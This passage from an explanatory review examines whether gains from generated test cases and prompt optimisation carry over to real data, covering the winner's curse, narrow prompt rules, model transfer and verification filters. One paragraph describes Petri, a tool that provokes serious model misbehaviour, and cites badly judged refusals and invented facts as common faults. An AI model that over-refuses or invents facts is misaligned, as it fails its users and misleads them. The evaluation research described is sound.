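Gemini came out far ahead on both sets, but it would on almost any reasonable test. Xu and colleagues also found that their three models ranked a group of weaker open models in the same order, even though each favoured itself over its close rivals. So agreement about a large gap is poor evidence that a generated test can distinguish two similar models. Similar average scores can also hide different weaknesses. Llama's overall scores in Italian were nearly the same on both sets, but its weakest point was accuracy on the generated questions and relevance on the human-written ones.

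Sheahan and Carroll report that a targeted test ranked models in nearly the same order as ordinary conversations did. They ranked models by how often a judge found a problem in the models' replies to prompts from ordinary conversations in WildChat, and compared this ranking with published results from Petri, a tool that generates conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. For the 11 models in both rankings, 53 of the 55 pairs were in the same order. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have scored other OpenAI models too leniently, although another OpenAI judge gave nearly the same order.

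One explanation is that a model's everyday behaviour predicts how it will act under pressure. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest a less encouraging one, that common faults such as invented facts or badly judged refusals determine much of the Petri score. The tests would then agree because both measure general quality, and the agreement would reveal little about the rare, serious failures that Petri is meant to find. Comparing the rankings separately for each kind of failure would help decide between these explanations.

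## Whether gains on generated tests transfer

Suppose the refund shop tunes its prompt on 24 generated cases and the score rises from 60% to 90%. The new prompt may still do no better with customers. There are four places where the shop could check whether the gain transfers:

- new cases from the same generator, such as day-30 requests in months it hasn't used yet
- real requests, or cases that someone else wrote independently
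- another target model, in case the shop changes supplier
- another optimiser, in case the shop keeps the cases but uses a different method to rewrite the prompt or train a model

A gain can shrink for three reasons. One is *selection noise*. The shop keeps the prompt with the best score, and the best score is partly luck. Another is that the prompt has picked up narrow instructions, which fit the generator's cases but not the customers' requests. The third is wrong labels, which teach the prompt the generator's mistakes, such as the rule that day 29 is the last day for a refund. Testing on fresh generated cases as well as real ones helps to tell these apart:

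| Cause | Gain on fresh cases from the same generator | Gain on real data |
|---|---|---|
| Selection noise | smaller | smaller |
| Narrow instructions | about the same | smaller |
| Wrong labels | about the same, if the generator repeats its mistake | smaller, or a loss |

If the gain shrinks only on real data, the shop has to check the labels to decide between the last two causes.

### How much of the best score is luck

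If a prompt is right 70% of the time, its score on 24 cases has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 24), or about 9.4 percentage points. If 20 equally good prompts had independent errors, the best score would on average be about 1.87 standard errors, or about 17 points, above the true value. The shop would see 87% and might believe it had made progress. With 500 cases, the standard error is 2.0 points, and the best score would be only about 4 points too high.

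In practice all 20 prompts usually face the same cases, which reduces the effect. If the 24 cases happen to be easy, every prompt scores well, and that luck doesn't help any one of them to win. Only cases that some prompts get right and others get wrong can affect the choice. If any two prompts differ in this way on a share *d* of the cases, the winner of 20 looks too good by about

1.87 × √(*d* / 2*n*),

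where *n* is the number of cases. Independent prompts with 70% accuracy would differ on 42% of cases, which gives the 17 points again. Rewrites of a single prompt are more alike. If they differ on 10% of cases, the figure is about 8.5 points.

Real candidates aren't equally good, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the expected real part as

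real lead = measured lead × *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²),

where both leads are over the average candidate, *s* is the spread of the candidates' true accuracies and *e* is the noise that they don't share. With rewrites that differ on 10% of 24 cases, *e* is about 4.6 points. If *s* is 3 points, only about 30% of the winner's lead is real.

Hu and Tang tested this on Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of questions. Hu and Tang also scored the versions on 600 other questions. When the loop used 16 questions to choose, between 1% and 51% of the winner's measured lead was real, depending on the setting. The first rewrite often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of new versions were better than the one they would replace.

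A further study, with its design fixed in advance, found that the final prompt's score exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the loop selected prompts using 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256. Established optimisers also overstate their gains. With 16 validation questions, GEPA did so by up to 26 points and MIPROv2 by up to 7.

Stricter rules for accepting a new version didn't lead to better final prompts than keeping whichever version scored higher. This may be because, when a loop reuses its questions, later versions already have to beat an inflated score after the first lucky win. Correcting the reported gain was easier. Scoring the first and last prompts on 64 unused questions removed the bias on average, although a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

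### Two studies of held-out gains

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap on a realistic task. The agent, built on GPT-5.4, searches a collection of news articles and writes a report with citations. A report with a wrong answer scores 0. Other reports score up to 1, depending mostly on whether the cited pages exist, are relevant and support the claims. GEPA rewrote the agent's two prompts using 24 training tasks and chose between versions on 24 validation tasks. The final test had 500 tasks, and no topic appeared in more than one of the three sets.

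The validation score rose from 0.672 to 0.874, but the test score rose only from 0.702 to 0.781. The test gain was clearly above zero (95% interval 0.051 to 0.107) but less than 40% of the validation gain. A second run gained 0.290 on validation and 0.130 on the test, and a third gained 0.147 on validation and 0.112 on the test.

Memorisation probably doesn't explain the result, even though nearly half of the winning prompts' text consisted of training questions with their answers. The new prompts gained only 0.090 on those questions, about the same as on the test. The validation tasks also covered different topics, so copied training answers could hardly have raised the validation score.

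Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap of 0.123 between the two gains to selection noise, and the numbers are consistent with that explanation. On the test, the change in score had a standard deviation of about 0.32 across tasks, so the standard error of an average over 24 tasks is about 0.065. The gap is about two standard errors, and GEPA had picked the best of seven versions.

The test gain also depended on the feedback given to the optimiser. It averaged 0.075 when the feedback showed which citations had failed and why. When the feedback was only the total score, the validation score rose by 0.040 but the test score fell by 0.021, so a developer who looked only at validation would have adopted prompts that made the agent slightly worse. There were only two runs of each kind, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain.

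In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) tuned prompts for two small GPT models on law, mathematics, general knowledge, privacy and instruction-following, and looked at which answers changed. Across 17 edited prompts, accuracy rose by 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 on held-out tests. The optimiser also had access to the validation questions and the target model's mistakes on them, so the gap may partly reflect fitting to those questions as well as selection noise.

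The averages don't show how many individual answers changed. In one run, on deciding whether a courtroom statement counts as hearsay, the new prompt raised validation accuracy from 76% to 96%, but on the 49 test questions it fixed seven answers and broke six. In another run, on instruction-following, the new prompt fixed twelve and broke two. Rerunning a prompt without editing it also changes some answers, but probably not many. On one set of 42 questions, rerunning an unchanged prompt altered one outcome, while an edited prompt altered ten.

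### Instructions that fit only the tuning cases

A prompt can also do well on new cases of the kind it was tuned on but fail when the task changes slightly. *TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from object counting. Listing every item before counting is a broad instruction, while treating tomatoes as vegetables is a narrow one that helps only when the input mentions tomatoes. Optimisers tend to add narrow instructions because each one fixes a mistake that has just occurred.

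Fu and colleagues tuned prompts on logic puzzles with three objects and then tested them on versions with five and seven. An earlier optimiser, TextGrad, did well on new three-object puzzles, for example raising accuracy on puzzles about swapped objects from 84.5% to 89.8%. But on seven-object puzzles, averaged over two kinds of puzzle and two models, accuracy fell from 42.0% to 39.8% while the prompt grew from 41 tokens to 351. Neither model was the one used for tuning, so the change of model may explain part of the loss.

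TextReg, their remedy, acts at three points in the loop:

1. Before each rewrite, a model sorts the proposed corrections into general rules, patches for a single case and matters of style. It keeps only the general rules, and gives more weight to corrections that have come up before.
2. After the rewrite, the system checks whether the prompt has grown by more than 20%, and a model judges whether its rules have become narrower.
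3. If either has happened, the next rewrite includes an instruction to shorten or generalise, provided that it still makes the necessary correction.

TextReg's prompts reached 47.0% accuracy on the same seven-object puzzles with 160 tokens. Their shortness alone doesn't explain this result, since another optimiser's prompts were shorter, at 131 tokens, but reached 43.9%. TextReg's accuracy on the three-object puzzles, however, fell by about two points.

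Across all five- and seven-object puzzles and four test models, TextReg beat TextGrad by an average of 7.0 points, but it made about twice as many calls to the model that writes the revisions. When TextGrad could use a similar number of calls to choose among eight rewrites at each step, the lead shrank to 2.3 points. So controlling the rules seems to help, though much of the original advantage came from more searching.

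A mathematical argument also favours plain prompts. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, start from a standard bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √( (−ln *P* + ln(*m*/δ)) / 2*m* ),

where *m* is the number of training examples and *P* is the probability that a language model would have assigned to the prompt before seeing the results. A long, peculiar prompt has a tiny *P*, so the bound allows a large gap between training and test error.

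In one experiment on prompts for detecting hate speech, the prompt that did worse in training did better on the test. Tuning for accuracy alone produced a long definition with 8.7% error in training and 14.1% on the test. Tuning for a guaranteed upper bound on error produced "Is this hate speech?", with 13.1% error in training and 11.2% on the test. The bound was weak, guaranteeing only that the short prompt's error would be below 47%, and the comparison rests on one prompt of each kind.

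### Moving a prompt to another model or optimiser

Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, tested whether prompts tuned for one model also help others. They used six optimisers to tune prompts for eight models on 559 chess puzzles, and tested the prompts on another 559. They then tried the best prompt from each of seven models on the other seven. Of the 49 combinations, 31 did better than the plain starting prompt, 16 did worse and two did the same.

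A large gain on one model did not mean the prompt would help others. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most from tuning, rising from 26.3% to an average of 33.9% with its best optimiser, but its best prompt made five of the seven other models worse. That prompt came from an optimiser that relies heavily on worked examples, which may suit some models better than others. The prompt tuned for Jev 1.13, a weak player that can only choose from a list of legal moves, improved all seven other models. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, above the 16.3% average from the best optimiser run on DeepSeek itself.

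The changes on other models were mostly small, and Lesort and colleagues measured transfer on the same test puzzles they had used to score and choose each prompt. A prompt that happened to suit those puzzles could therefore have scored well on several models. Testing the prompts on new puzzles would settle this, and the benchmark makes new puzzles easy to obtain.

The study also tested whether better puzzle-solving led to better play. Three of the tuned models played up to ten moves from standard openings against a strong chess program. Their moves were slightly better on average than with the original prompts, but the differences could easily be due to chance. Unlike puzzles, most game positions don't contain a winning tactic, so the test resembles tuning on day-30 requests and then serving ordinary customers.

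The best evidence that generated cases are useful with other optimisers is still Forge's, whose cases improved the scores of three other prompt optimisers and a training method. In the chess results, Flash Lite gained 7.6 points from one optimiser and 0.7 from another with the same puzzles. A developer who had tried only the second might have concluded that the puzzles were useless for tuning.

### An early warning from 2021

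Researchers raised the same doubts about human-written adversarial questions. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested whether training on such questions makes models more reliable. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to three groups. Two groups earned a bonus for each question that fooled a particular reading model, and the third wrote questions without a model. All three saw the same passages and received the same base pay.

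For each passage, the researchers took the questions that had fooled the model. For comparison they drew the same number at random from everything the adversarial group had written, and the same number again from the group without a model. These are the shares of exactly correct answers when they added each set to the original training data of a RoBERTa model, with BERT as the model to fool:

| Training data | Bartolo's questions against RoBERTa | DROP | NewsQA | SQuAD |
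|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 15.7% | 37.2% | 38.6% | 61.9% |
| Plus questions that fooled BERT | 25.2% | 43.3% | 33.9% | 58.2% |
| Plus random questions from the adversarial group | 24.6% | 46.5% | 41.6% | 65.3% |
| Plus ordinary questions | 16.1% | 40.2% | 44.2% | 66.6% |

The adversarial questions helped on the first two test sets, whose questions were also written to defeat a model. On news articles and ordinary Wikipedia questions, adding the questions that fooled BERT made the model perform worse than adding none. This pattern was typical of the study's twelve outside datasets. When the researchers trained a BERT model on the new questions alone, ordinary questions gave significantly better results than adversarial ones on nine of the twelve.

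Most of the harm came from selecting questions that BERT got wrong. On NewsQA, random questions from the adversarial group were only 2.6 points behind the ordinary ones, while the questions that had fooled BERT were another 7.7 points behind.

The selected questions covered a narrower range. In the validation set, 50 of them began with "when", compared with 148 of the ordinary ones, probably because BERT was good at finding dates. Wrong labels may also have contributed. Other workers checked about a fifth of the questions, and the researchers discarded a writer's work only if at least 20% of those checks failed. Selecting questions that BERT got wrong would have increased the share of remaining questions that were invalid. The study doesn't separate the two explanations, though checking every question that BERT got wrong would have helped.

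### Why other studies report gains

Several later results are more encouraging. Forge's cases raised scores on real test questions, VHG's verified problems improved a solver on existing math test sets, and repairing R-Zero's invalid questions made them more useful for training. *$S^3$-R1* (2026), which trains a model to search for documents and answer questions, compared several kinds of training data and got the best results by mixing the original data with verified questions based on hard examples. Leaving out verification made the results worse, and a model trained only on generated questions made no progress.

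Verification and mixing are therefore two likely differences from the 2021 study. Mixing can't be enough, because the models in the table above also trained on a mixture. The later studies also mostly tested on the same dataset or subject that their generators started from, whereas the losses in 2021 appeared on datasets unlike the training data. The 2021 questions did help on test sets written in the same adversarial way. So the results don't necessarily conflict, and trying the newer methods on a dozen unrelated datasets would show how far their gains extend.

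More verification isn't always better either. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (Gureja, Tommasone et al., 2025) varied how strictly it filtered generated programming problems and measured the effect on six benchmarks. For each problem, one model wrote a solution and some tests, and the solution had to pass the tests to enter the training data. This checks the reference answer but not whether the problem is well posed. Every version of the training data had the same number of generated examples.

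Requiring solutions to pass two tests instead of one raised the trained model's success rate by 3 points, but requiring three or four lowered it again. The stricter filters removed a disproportionate share of the hard problems. We would expect this if the model writes more wrong tests for hard problems. Suppose that 5% of the tests for easy problems are wrong and 30% of those for hard ones. With one test, the filter keeps 95% of the correct easy solutions and 70% of the correct hard ones. With four, it keeps 81% and 24%. In a separate comparison, training data with more hard problems beat data with more easy ones by 6 points, even under a loose filter.

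Improving the tests helped more reliably than adding more of them. Tests aimed at unusual inputs and neglected parts of the solution gave 3 points more than basic ones. Requiring solutions to pass only 70% of the tests improved the trained model further when the tests were the better ones, but lowered performance with the basic tests because it let in too many faulty solutions.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) explains the trade-off in a simple statistical model. Filtering removes noise from the generated data, but the surviving examples reflect the verifier's bias. Generating more data reduces the remaining noise but not this bias. Sheen and Zhou (2026) analyze a similar model in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* and derive different error bounds depending on how the filter's threshold compares with the noise in the data and the error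 of the model that generated them. The best filter strictness therefore varies, and a developer has to find it by measuring held-out performance.

A verifier can also help by controlling difficulty. *SynthRL* (2025) generates questions about images and has the target model attempt each one several times before deciding whether to keep it. Training on the questions that passed gave an average accuracy of 57.2%, compared with 55.8% without verification. When a different model verified the questions, accuracy was 55.7%. So the benefit may have come more from choosing questions at the right level for the target than from removing invalid ones.

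### What a developer should check

These results support using real data to choose between prompts, as Forge does, even if only generated cases are used to rewrite them. The validation set needs to be fairly large. In Hu and Tang's experiments, 16 questions were far too few, and even with 256, a final score was up to 5 points too high.

The developer also needs a final test that plays no part in tuning, and should use it only once. In a trial by Mitra and Mahmud on 64 test questions, the tuned prompt scored 73.4% when the optimiser had no access to the questions and 95.3% when it did. A developer who revises the prompt after seeing the final result has turned the test into another validation set and needs a new final test. The final test should also cover topics not used in tuning, as in Lumer and colleagues' study, so that it doesn't include near-copies of the tuning cases.

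The final test has to be large enough to detect the gain. If the old and new prompts score differently on 15% of cases, the standard error of the difference is about 4.8 points with 64 cases and 1.7 points with 500. A 5-point gain would be hard to distinguish from chance with 64 cases but fairly clear with 500.

A second generator can help find narrow instructions before the real data run out. The shop could ask a different model to write day-30 requests from the policy alone. If the new prompt does well on the original generator's requests but not on these, it has probably adapted to the way the original generator writes. The evidence for this step is indirect. Gureja and colleagues found that tests from several models produced better training data than tests from one, at least for C++ and Java. Two generators can make the same mistake about the policy, so agreement between them doesn't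 replace the test on real requests.

Finally, the developer should check that the new prompt hasn't broken ordinary cases. In the earlier example, failures on day-30 requests add 1.2 percentage points to the shop's overall error rate. A prompt that fixed all of those failures but broke 1.3% of the other requests would leave the shop slightly worse off. The shop would need about 230 ordinary requests, all of which the old prompt handled correctly, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the new failures. It should also run the old prompt on them a second time, to learn how many answers change even when the prompt stays the same.
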